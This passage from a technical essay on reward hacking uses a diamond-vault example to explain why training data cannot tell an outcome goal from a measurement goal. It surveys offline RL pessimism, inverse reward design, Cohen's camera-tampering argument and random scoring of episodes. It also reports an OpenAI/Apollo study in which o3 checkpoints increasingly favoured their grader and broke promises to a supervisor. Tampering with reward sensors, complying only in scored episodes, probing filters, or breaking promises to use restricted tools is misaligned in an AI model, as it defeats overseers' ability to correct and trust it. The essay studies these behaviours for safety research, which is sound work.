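Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split a policy's value in the same way. Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one policy would do from data collected under another. Bounds that assume only a limited range are known as Manski bounds, after the econometrician Charles Manski. Khan and colleagues narrow them by assuming that similar cases have similar average responses. If $\mu(x)$ is the average response in case $x$ and $d$ is a measure of distance, they require

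$$|\mu(x)-\mu(x')|\le L\,d(x,x')$$

for every pair of cases. Each covered case $x'$ then limits the response in an uncovered case $x$:

$$\max_{x'}\,[\mu(x')-L\,d(x,x')]\;\le\;\mu(x)\;\le\;\min_{x'}\,[\mu(x')+L\,d(x,x')].$$

They prove that averaging these limits gives the tightest bounds the assumption allows.

Suppose that each of B's uncovered states lies 0.2 away from a covered state worth 0.7, and that no other covered state gives a tighter limit. With $L=1$, the uncovered states are worth between 0.5 and 0.9, and B's value lies between 0.83 and 0.95. B's worst case now beats A's best, and it does so for any $L$ below about 1.17. Khan and colleagues suggest asking how large $L$ could be before the decision changed, and advise against fixing it in advance.

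They tested the method on click records from Yahoo's front page. In their simulation, the logging policy never showed certain articles to certain users, and they evaluated policies that would. Overlap failed for 4.3% to 16.8% of visits. With $L=1$, their intervals were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the Manski bounds. Data can also show that $L$ is too small. On another dataset, the fitted responses violated the limit for $L=1$ in every run with 3,000 or more observations.

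In the vault, the result depends almost entirely on how the designers measure distance. If they compare camera images, a perfect fake is at distance zero from a real diamond and must have the same value, so they have assumed a measurement goal. If they use $|y-y'|+|m-m'|$ instead, the two kinds of ordinary case are 2 apart and differ in value by 1. The data are then consistent with $L=\tfrac12$, which would make a fake worth exactly ½ and rule out both goals. Each goal requires $L=1$, and at $L=1$ a fake can again be worth anything from 0 to 1. Khan and colleagues warn more generally that the covered cases give only a minimum for $L$, because the response may be much less smooth where there are no data.

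### Dropping the cases without overlap

Statisticians often change the question instead. For example, they trim the sample by discarding units with extreme treatment probabilities, as the 10% rule does. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (Ma, Huang and Namkoong, 2025) points out that trimming reduces the variance of an estimate but biases it as an answer to the original question. In the paper's example, the bias grows as the region without overlap gets larger.

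Overlap weighting, a gentler version of trimming, weights each stratum by $e(1-e)$, where $e$ is the probability of treatment. The weight is largest at $e=\tfrac12$, where doctors may be unsure what to do. According to *A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection* (2024), it can be hard to say what population the weighted result describes. The trimmed population in Labrecque's example is easy to describe because only the tertiary hospitals remain.

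In the vault with $\varepsilon=0$, the product $e(1-e)$ is zero at both camera readings, so trimming would leave nothing to study. But the designers can still restrict a promise about the system's behaviour to covered states. The promise has to apply to the states a plan may lead to as well as the state it starts from, because a system with a measurement goal may decide to tamper with the camera image while everything is still normal.

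Another difficulty is that a policy affects how often it leaves the covered states, whereas patients don't choose whether they are hard to study. If we drop the uncovered states, A averages $0.80/0.98\approx0.82$ and B averages $0.68/0.70\approx0.97$. B looks far better because the calculation ignores the 30% of cases where its outcome is unknown.

For a fair comparison, the designers must specify what happens on those occasions. For example, a guard could take over whenever the system is about to enter an uncovered state. If a takeover is worth 0.2, A's total is 0.804 and B's is 0.74.

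### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of records to choose a policy, without trying any out. Picking the policy with the highest estimated value can mislead, because a policy with few records may come first by luck. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) reviews a remedy called pessimism, which picks the policy with the highest lower bound on its value.

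Let $V^-(\pi)$ be a valid lower bound on the value of policy $\pi$, let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest such bound, and let $\pi_c$ be any policy we would like to match. Then

$$V(\pi_c)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi_c)-V^-(\hat\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi_c)-V^-(\pi_c).$$

The first step holds because $\hat\pi$ is worth at least its lower bound, and the second because no policy has a higher lower bound than $\hat\pi$. The right-hand side depends only on how far the lower bound for $\pi_c$ falls below its true value. The records therefore need to cover only one good policy.

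Covering one good path takes much less data than covering every path. A task with two choices at each of 20 steps has over a million paths if every sequence of choices leads somewhere different. No dataset of reasonable size covers them all, but it may well cover a good one.

Suppose the vault's records cover the honest plan, which keeps the diamond safe with probability 0.95. The plan that doctors the picture leads to uncovered states, so its lower bound is close to 0. Apart from estimation error, a pessimistic choice keeps the diamond safe with probability at least 0.95, even though the records contain no fakes and cannot separate the two goals. This assumes that the labels in the covered states are correct.

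*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves that, in a class of linear problems, no method can do much better than pessimism with the same dataset. *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) finds pessimism effective for guarantees of this kind, but says it may not have a special role in offline optimisation as a whole.

Caution can also mean limiting regret. If the designers choose A, their regret is at most $0.98-0.80=0.18$. If they choose B, it is at most $0.82-0.68=0.14$. Minimising the worst regret favours B, although A has the better worst value. Choosing B with a probability of about 56% lowers the maximum expected regret to about 0.08. Jiang and Xie give a similar example in which randomising halves the regret. For a vault whose owners most want to avoid losing the diamond, the worst value seems the better criterion.

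### Inverse reward design

The same idea can apply to a hand-written reward function. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The training environment has only dirt, grass and targets, so the engineer's reward function doesn't account for lava. A robot that follows this function literally may drive straight through lava.

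Their robot treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. Let $w$ be the true weights on the features of a route, $\tilde w$ the weights that the engineer wrote down, and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the routes that $\tilde w$ produces in the training environment. They assume that

$$\Pr(\tilde w\mid w)\propto \exp(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi),$$

so the engineer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in training, more reliably so for a larger $\beta$. No training route crosses lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever the engineer writes, and the true weight on lava drops out of the formula. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's beliefs about lava stay exactly as they were.

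The robot then samples many possible weights from its updated beliefs and takes the route with the highest worst-case reward. The worst case matters because maximising the expected reward would be the same as planning with the average weights and ignoring the uncertainty.

In a second version, which is closer to the vault example, the robot has two sensors that give matching readings for every kind of terrain in training. In the test environment, lava registers as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. The cautious robot heads for a target that both sensors identify correctly.

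A system unsure whether its owners meant $y$ or $m$ could make the same calculation. Doctoring the picture is worth nothing if they meant $y$, so the worst case favours the honest plan. If the system takes the worst case separately in each state, it maximises $\min(y,m)$, which equals $y\,m$. In a fire, it might leave the diamond on its pedestal rather than carry it to a safe room without a camera.

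Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that taking the worst case at each step worked better than taking it over a whole route. The step-by-step calculation needs only one bad sample for each terrain, whereas the whole-route calculation needs a single sample that is bad for every terrain at once. They also had to choose a zero point for the rewards, because adding a constant to a feature can change which option has the best worst case, even though it makes no difference to a robot that maximises expected reward.

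The robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each terrain. It also did so without a lava indicator when the engineer's reward was a linear function of the raw sensor readings. The task became much harder when a classifier sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because it labelled some lava as target. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward.

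### Staying close to a reference policy

Another approach keeps the reward unchanged and limits how far the system may depart from familiar behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. It defines a proxy as a reward $\tilde R$ whose correlation $r$ with the true reward $R$ is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys until the controlled cars block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then speeds up, while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

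Let $\mu_\pi$ be the distribution of states and actions under policy $\pi$, and $\mu_0$ the one under the base policy. If $\Delta$ and $\tilde\Delta$ are the improvements of $\pi$ over the base policy in true and proxy reward, each in standard deviations, then

$$\Delta\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\tilde\Delta-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_0)}\right).$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence measures how far $\pi$ goes beyond the base policy's usual states and actions. The theorem requires the base policy to have some chance of visiting every state-action pair that $\pi$ visits, which is a form of positivity.

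With $\varepsilon=0$, all the protection comes from this requirement. The outcome and the measurement are perfectly correlated, so $r=1$ and the penalty term is zero. A designer who followed the formula would apply no penalty, and the system could doctor the picture unless something else kept it within the base policy's support.

Developers of language models usually penalise a different quantity, the KL divergence, which grows only slowly as an action becomes rarer under the base policy. Suppose a new policy doctors the picture 99% of the time. If the base policy did so once in a thousand cases, the KL divergence is about 6.8 and the square root of $\chi^2$ is about 31. If the base policy did so once in a million cases, the KL divergence only doubles, to 13.6, while the square root of $\chi^2$ rises to 990.

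Laidlaw and colleagues also argue for comparing the states that policies reach, not just their actions in each state. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked similar to the base policy action by action, but left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. These are median true rewards from three of their five environments (higher is better):

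| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented disaster in all three simulations. It also kept over 80% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulations, but only about a fifth in the pandemic simulation. These figures somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because they come from the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer could not observe.

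In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) make that criticism and instead choose the strength by worst-case reward. They train a policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. The correlation does not constrain the reward where the reference policy never goes, so the worst case there has no lower bound. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

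Another version, meant to avoid excessive caution, assumes the reward is a linear function of known features. It did best when the assumption held, but lost some of its advantage when tested on features it had not seen in training.

### Good surprises and unrecognised states

All these methods give up some opportunities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid "a giant pot of gold" as well as lava. They expect it will need to ask its designer questions. Unless it asks questions or deliberately explores, a cautious system never enters states its data don't cover, so it never collects the data that would show which are safe.

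The methods also rely on recognising uncovered states, and a perfect fake looks the same as a covered state. Suppose all of B's uncovered states are fakes, and a detector catches only a tenth of them. The designers then put $p$ at 0.03 instead of 0.30, and count the undetected fakes, 27% of cases, as real diamonds worth 1 each. They calculate that B is worth between 0.95 and 0.98, although it is worth only 0.68 to them. Because the detector misses most of the fakes, a pessimistic choice now picks B.

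Unusual actions may reveal a plan even when the resulting picture doesn't, but detectors can miss those actions too. Laidlaw and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both estimate the divergence with a discriminator, a network trained to tell the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method's discriminator had too little training, and that more training greatly reduced visits to states and actions that the reference policy never visits. Their discriminator detected no such visits in the pandemic and glucose simulations, but they acknowledge that it may have missed rare ones.

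### Caution outside the trained system

A designer's caution does not necessarily change the goal of an already trained system. The methods above choose a policy by calculating with explicit rewards or bounds, but a trained network may choose its actions in some other way, and its goal may still be the measurement.

Training the network on a cautious reward does not solve this if all the training cases are covered ($\varepsilon=0$). The cautious reward $\min(y,m)$ then equals $m$ in every training case, so the network receives the same rewards as before. By the earlier proof, we cannot tell from these rewards whether it has learned caution or a measurement goal.

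The designers can instead enforce caution from outside, with a filter that blocks plans leading to uncovered states. This protects the diamond whenever the filter works, whatever the system's goal. But suppose the filter blocks an attempt to doctor the picture with probability $b$, and the system can then go back to honest work at no cost. For a system with the measurement goal, making the attempt is worth

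$$0.99\,(1-b)+0.95\,b,$$

which is more than the 0.95 from honest work for any $b$ below 1. A better filter makes success rarer, but such a system still gains by trying unless a blocked attempt costs it something.

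## Discrepancies that training data cannot contain

The vault's owners can create training cases with a photograph over the lens by having someone hang one there. Other discrepant cases may be impossible to obtain, because collecting them would turn them into different cases. This would be the hardest kind of structural violation to fix. Researchers have made this claim about the reward signal itself and about behaviour that nobody scores.

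### The magic box

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is as good as it could be. The box is always right, so the example doesn't depend on a badly chosen measure. A camera points at the box, software reads the number from the image, and a reinforcement learner receives that number as its reward. The learner starts without a model of the world and has to learn from experience what its reward depends on.

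Cohen goes through the argument step by step in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview with the podcast Hear This Idea. The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. The reward may equal the number on the box, $y$, or the number the camera records, $m$. Both explanations fit the past rewards perfectly as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera.

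The agent can test whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the paper shows 1, the camera sees 1, the software reads 1, and the agent records a reward of 1. Its rewards still always match what the camera sees, but they no longer always match the box. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives a similar example, in which an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a smile glues a photograph of a smiling person to the lens.

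When the camera and the outcome disagree, the reward always follows the camera, so experiments that create such disagreements can only favour the hypothesis that reward depends on the camera. If the agent allows a 1% chance that something garbles its reward on any occasion, each disagreement multiplies the odds in favour of that hypothesis by at least 99.

This is the earlier situation in which discrepant cases are present but the labels follow the measurement. The vault's owners could fix that by opening the vault before labelling. Here, the designers could have a person read the box and type in the number. The reward would then be correct even when the camera was covered, which would refute the camera hypothesis. But every case would still fit the hypothesis that reward equals the number typed. Whatever the designers do, some number enters the learning algorithm, and no reward can differ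 from that number. The agent may therefore conclude that its designers wanted the reward itself to be sent, and, as Cohen and colleagues put it, "no observation can refute that".

The opposite conclusion is just as hard to refute. The sheet of paper shows that the reward doesn't always equal the number on the box, but designers who cared only about the box would have sent the same reward of 1 by mistake. An agent that treats rewards as evidence of what its designers want, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot does, could attribute the 1 to an error caused by the paper. The experiment favours the hypothesis that reward tracks what the camera sees only for an agent that chooses its actions by the reward it expects to receive.

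### When an agent would run the experiment

Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* discusses the paper's six assumptions one at a time. Four of them lead to the experiment:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It probably plans rationally under uncertainty, weighing what it could learn against the cost of learning it.
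3. It probably has no large inductive bias towards the box and against the camera.
4. An experiment to separate the two is possible, and is cheap according to both hypotheses.

A small calculation shows how these fit together. Suppose honest work earns 0.95 per step, covering the camera would earn 1 if the camera hypothesis is true, and the experiment costs 0.1 once. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of $p$ and cares about the next $T$ steps, the experiment is worthwhile when

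$$0.05\,p\,T>0.1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad T>\frac{2}{p}.$$

With $p=\tfrac12$, it is worthwhile for any agent that looks more than four steps ahead. The agent must look more than 200 steps ahead if $p=1\%$, and more than two billion if $p$ is one in a billion.

Cohen's exceptions mostly correspond to a small $p$ or a small $T$. An agent that has seen only chess boards would have a tiny $p$, because a world consisting only of a chess board is far simpler to specify than one with a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records who won. A myopic agent, which cares only about its next few rewards, has a small $T$. An agent that no longer learns can't use the result at all. Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent that violates the second assumption. It judges each plan by the worst of its plausible hypotheses, which discourages it from trying anything new.

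The remaining two assumptions are that an agent with a wide enough range of actions could probably gain lasting control of its reward, unless there is a theoretical argument against it, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat people who tried to stop it. Cohen and colleagues use these assumptions to argue that the result would be catastrophic, but the identification problem does not depend on them.

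The interviewers on Hear This Idea suggest that the designers could run the experiment themselves by covering the camera a few times during training and marking those rewards as wrong. Cohen replies that the mark also has to reach the agent, for example through a button press. The camera hypothesis then becomes "the number the camera sees, unless somebody has pressed the button", which fits all the data. This makes the hypothesis slightly more complicated, so with enough such additions an agent might dismiss it. Cohen would like to see research on whether this could work. If it did, it would be because of the agent's bias towards simple hypotheses, since both hypotheses would still fit the data.

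Cohen's essay raises a similar difficulty for feedback on hypothetical situations, which earlier seemed a promising way to handle a taped-over camera. If labellers see only the actions and observations in a hypothetical history, they may approve one in which something bad happened out of view. Their labels then fit the goal of producing histories that look good to them.

### Do trained systems pursue reward?

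Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects that a trained system need not be trying to get reward. The essay is about policy-gradient training, which uses reward to make certain actions more likely in certain situations. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the network's computations at the time, which were probably about rubbish. If the robot later finds out about the button, it has no obvious reason to press it. It may have a reason not to, because the resulting update would make it press the button more and tidy less.

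A common reply is that training selects systems that get a lot of reward. Turner answers with what amounts to the non-identifiability proof. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in training, then selecting for reward selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. So Turner and Cohen agree that the training data fit several goals. They disagree about which one training would produce, and therefore about whether the agent would ever put paper over the camera. Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until the agent can predict what pressing it would do.

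Cohen's main counter-argument is that an agent can't do some tasks well without trying to find out where reward comes from. For example, an agent might have to play one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it must use the first few runs to test what raises the score. Cohen argues that once it has learned this strategy, it will consider using it elsewhere. Cohen accepts that a chess program could excel simply by trying to win, but describes this as an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis that reward comes from winning.

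Turner also points out that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who single-mindedly pursue it. Cohen replies on Hear This Idea that evolution is slow and selects only on the lives people actually lead. It hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a learning algorithm with a model of the world could train on imagined situations of that kind.

The video-game example shows that a capable agent must treat some observation as evidence about its task, but not that it must value the observation for its own sake. A human player uses the score to find out what a game is about, but few players would be satisfied with a high number taped to the screen. However, Turner allows that training on a broad range of tasks may reinforce thinking about reward, and does not analyse the effects of pretraining on text. Developers now give large language models both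 kinds of training. Experiments that change what a model believes about its grader, described in the next section, are probably better evidence on this question than either argument.

### Behaviour that nobody scores

*Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) makes a claim about missing data that does not assume that the system pursues reward or has any internal goal. The paper counts an episode as scored if the system's behaviour in it has consequences, such as a training update, an evaluation result or a decision about deployment. Let $Z=1$ for scored episodes and $Z=0$ for the rest.

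Two systems could guard the vault under a rule never to move the diamond without a written order, one following the rule in every shift and the other only in shifts it expects to be scored. The training loss depends only on scored shifts, so if the systems behave identically in all of those, no amount of training data can distinguish them. The proof is the same as for outcome goals and measurement goals, with unscored shifts in place of discrepant states.

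*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states a similar theorem about evaluations, for hypotheses that differ only in situations the evaluator never examined. The theorem assumes only that the evaluator examined finitely many situations, so it applies to every behavioural test, including many that work well in practice.

*Norms at a Price* contrasts unscored shifts with sparse coverage, which more diverse data can fix. CoinRun's training levels lacked randomly placed coins only because nobody had put any there, and adding them to 2% of levels made a big difference. Baum and colleagues argue that the data needed to distinguish an outcome goal from a measurement goal are "not sparse but unobtainable", because using an unscored shift for training means scoring it.

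Disguising a test arguably does not help distinguish a system that pursues the outcome from one that pursues the measurement. If the owners make a scored shift look like one that nobody will check, they only add another kind of scored shift to the training data. The two systems can still behave differently on unscored shifts if some other feature distinguishes those shifts from scored ones. Recordings from deployment have the same limitation, since they become scored episodes once the owners train on them.

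The ambiguity matters in practice only if some shifts in deployment go unscored and the system can predict better than chance which ones. Baum and colleagues do not say which of the two systems training is more likely to produce. The one that ignores scoring is simpler, which counts in its favour. However, a pretrained network can already respond to context, and training may produce the other system by reusing that ability.

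### Choosing what to score after the fact

Training data cannot contain unscored behaviour, but researchers may still be able to infer it. Similarly, pollsters can estimate the views of voters they never speak to by choosing at random whom to ask.

Suppose the vault records every shift in the same way, and a random draw decides after each shift whether anybody will score the recording. Christiano proposes a scheme of this kind in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, a post on Arbital. The system has already acted by the time of the draw, so its behaviour can't depend on the result. Let $X$ be everything it could observe during the shift, and let $C=1$ if it followed the rule. Then

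$$
\begin{aligned}
\Pr(C=1\mid Z=0)&=\sum_x \Pr(C=1\mid X=x,\,Z=0)\,\Pr(X=x\mid Z=0)\\
&=\sum_x \Pr(C=1\mid X=x,\,Z=1)\,\Pr(X=x\mid Z=0).
\end{aligned}
$$

This is the adjustment formula with scoring as the treatment. The random draw guarantees unconfoundedness. Positivity requires every kind of shift that occurs to have some chance of being scored. If that chance is the same for all shifts, the right-hand side is the share of scored shifts in which the system followed the rule. The behaviour in unscored shifts is then identifiable, even though the data contain no unscored shifts.

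*Norms at a Price* is consistent with this, because its result covers only systems that comply wherever scoring is possible. Such systems comply in every kind of shift when scoring is possible in all of them.

It also means predicting the draw better than chance is not enough to create the ambiguity. Suppose the owners score 10% of day shifts but only 0.1% of night shifts. Darkness is then a strong cue that a shift won't be scored, but the owners still score about 100 of every 100,000 night shifts. If a system broke the rule in half of its night shifts, they would catch it about 50 times. The weak overlap makes the estimate for night shifts less precise, but the rate of violations is still identifiable.

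The ambiguity returns if some cue reduces the chance of scoring to zero. Suppose 30% of shifts are at sites that forbid recording, and the system can tell which ones they are. If it follows the rule in 99.9% of shifts elsewhere, its overall rate could be anything from 69.9% to 99.9%. The date can also be a cue. If the draws stop when the trial period ends, the results can't establish how the system behaves on later shifts, so the draws have to continue for as long as the system operates.

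The draws also don't show why a system complies. A system that follows the rule only because somebody might score the shift produces the same data as one that would follow it anyway. By Skalse and colleagues' test, this ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting behaviour as long as every shift keeps the same chance of being scored. It starts to matter if the owners end the scheme because the results look good.

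Scoring randomly selected episodes can't correct a faulty score either. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, first suggested that a simple automatic comparison with an independent label would rule out reward hacking, but changed position in the discussion that followed. A model that minimises its actual error and one that minimises the error the grading system computes behave identically in every training episode without tampering. Random selection draws only from shifts that occur, so if nobody tampers with the camera in any of them, the scores fit both an outcome goal and a measurement goal.

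Rare failures are a further problem. If 3,000 randomly scored shifts contain no violation, the owners can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 0.1%. That still allows 1,000 violations in a million shifts, and a single one could lose the diamond. *Low stakes alignment*, also by Christiano, explains when this kind of correction after the fact is good enough. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can cost, $k$ the delay before retraining, and $T$ the number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to at most a constant times

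$$\rho\,k\sqrt T.$$

Suppose there are 10,000 decisions and a delay of one, ignoring the constant. If the worst decision loses a thousandth of the diamond's value, the bound on the total loss is a tenth of a diamond. If it can lose the whole diamond, the bound is 100 diamonds, which doesn't rule out losing the owner's only diamond. Christiano also notes that the usual proof of such bounds doesn't cover neural networks, for which the argument is heuristic.

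### Uncollected, costly and impossible cases

Missing cases can be sorted by what it would take to obtain them with a correct label:

| | Vault example | Why it is missing | What the owners can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncollected | A photograph over the lens | Nobody has staged one | Stage some, and open the vault before labelling |
| Costly | A real opportunity for a highly capable system to steal the diamond | A test could lose the diamond | Use a replica, or keep the system away from such situations |
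| Impossible | A night shift that nobody scores, together with its score | Scoring it would make it a scored shift | Choose at random which shifts to score |

A case can be hard to include in training data because it is dangerous or because it is hard to label. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) focus on danger and call for rules on AI systems "that cannot be safely tested". They think tests are unlikely to reveal the dangerous tendencies of sufficiently capable agents that plan over the long term, and propose that developers should not be allowed to build such agents. Using a replica diamond makes a test safer, but if the system can recognise the replica, the test shows the owners only how the system behaves with replicas.

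A pair of cases from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difficulty with labels. In both, the camera will show the diamond on its pedestal, but in one the diamond will be gone. Only that case distinguishes the two reporters introduced earlier, and using it in training requires someone to know that the diamond is gone. The owners know this if they removed it themselves. If only the AI could have removed it, they may need a better inspection method than anyone has, but such a method could exist.

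No inspection method can produce a reward that differs from the reward the agent receives, so a case of that kind belongs in the bottom row. The sites that forbid recording don't belong there, because their shifts are missing due to a contract. If those sites agreed to random checks, the owners could estimate how the system behaves there, even in shifts nobody scored.

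## Testing a trained model with new discrepant cases

An evaluator can test a trained system on discrepant cases even if the training data contained none. Moving the coin in CoinRun was one such test. Because the evaluator chooses the cases, positivity can hold by design, as in a randomised trial.

Such tests are harder to build for language models trained by reinforcement learning. The measurement is often a score from a grader, an automated process that evaluates the model's answers, and a discrepant case is one in which the grader rewards something the developer doesn't want. An evaluator could describe such a grader in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise the test and do what it predicts the testers would like. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed the model's beliefs about the grader.

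### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The study is by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for scheming. The researchers first have a language model write thousands of memos, articles and manuals set in a world where some false claim is true. They then train the model they want to test on these documents, so that it absorbs the claim as background knowledge.

They make two copies of the model. One learns that OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and that OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops. The other learns the reverse. Both copies then write code for the same tasks. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of their programs that use comprehensions, the measure of sensitivity to the grader is

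$$\Delta=\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

The researchers added the second authority because of a problem in early trials, which used only one. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might follow a grader's preference because it assumes users share it.

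A simple model shows what the contrast identifies. Let $b$ be the model's existing habit, and let $g$ and $d$ be the weights it gives to the preferences of the grader and the developer, all in log-odds. Then

$$\Delta=(b+g-d)-(b-g+d)=2(g-d).$$

The habit cancels, but only the difference between the weights is identifiable. The two preferences are always opposed in the documents, so they are perfectly collinear, as $y$ and $m$ were in the regression on ordinary cases. The gap is zero both for a model that gives the two authorities large, equal weights and for one that ignores them. Comparing two further copies, one in which both authorities prefer comprehensions and one in which both prefer for-loops, would give $2(g+d)$ and distinguish these two models, if the documents had no other effect.

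### Sensitivity to the grader during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

The experiment used three choices of coding style that have no right answer: comprehensions or for-loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors gracefully or stopping at once. The four authorities were the grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, the fictional EU law. There were 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents and then took 14 coding evaluations.

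The average gap in the grader's favour rose from the early to the late checkpoint against all three other authorities, with a posterior probability that rounds to 1.000 in each case. The rise was clear on short Python tasks, but on a set of coding tasks built around ethical dilemmas, the gap between grader and users more likely fell than rose. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's post on the study, describes the gaps between the other authorities as near zero throughout. The gap between users and EU law probably rose, but by much less than the gaps in the grader's favour.

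They also ran a version in which the stakes were higher than quotation marks. The model needs a restricted tool to finish a coding task, and can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy has learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while the leadership demands honesty, and the other has learned the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise (the last column is a direct calculation):

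| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

An evaluator who saw only the 9% figure might have called the late checkpoint honest. A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

### Did the documents install the belief?

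We can infer a goal from these gaps only if the documents changed what the model believes and the model uses that belief when it acts. Every checkpoint answered direct questions about the documents accurately, but the models often failed to mention this knowledge while coding. The late checkpoint mentioned it more often than the early one. In the longest fifth of responses on ten of the evaluations, the share that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1% to 11%.

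A model that uses its new beliefs twice as often will show roughly twice the gap, even if its goal hasn't changed. The pairs without a grader can't rule out this explanation, since doubling a gap near zero leaves it near zero. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled the documents correctly. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pair with a grader.

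That is the right check, but the overlap is weak. On each of those ten evaluations, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses passed the filter, and on several, none did. The filtered averages cover only seven or eight of the 14 evaluations. The responses that passed may also be unusual, because a model that mentions the grader while coding is probably already reasoning about how it will be scored. More frequent recall explains some of the rise, but it is hard to say how much.

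### Do the copies differ in anything else?

The two copies must also be alike in everything else that affects the result. The researchers matched the number and length of the documents for each authority. The documents described only what the authorities prefer, and not AI models obeying them, because a model could have imitated the behaviour it read about. In the promise task, both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of promise-breaking well below its original level, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. Such an effect cancels out when the copies are compared if it is equally strong in both.

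Each rate comes from a single copy, so chance differences between training runs could also affect the results. When the team ran one setting five times on a smaller model, with an earlier recipe, the final rates were between 82% and 86%. The five document sets overlapped by more than 80%, so rates from independent sets would probably vary more. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 78 percentage points.

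Believability is harder to match. Højmark and colleagues argue that flaws in the documents can't explain a change between checkpoints, because every checkpoint read the same ones. That holds only if the flaws affect all checkpoints equally. As a model gains experience of graders, it might find it more plausible that graders care about quotation marks and less plausible that executives do. When asked to rate the documents' realism, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings for all authorities. The researchers treat this as weak evidence, since a model's stated opinion of a document may not reflect how much the model learned from it.

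The best support for the method comes from models whose tendencies were known in advance. The team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the authority that the version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training. They may be right, because the original model had leaned further that way, but somebody testing an unfamiliar model would not have that explanation.

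Another check used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the files containing the tests. In the report's terms, their training included discrepant cases labelled according to the measurement. On comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

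### Does the model treat the test as real use?

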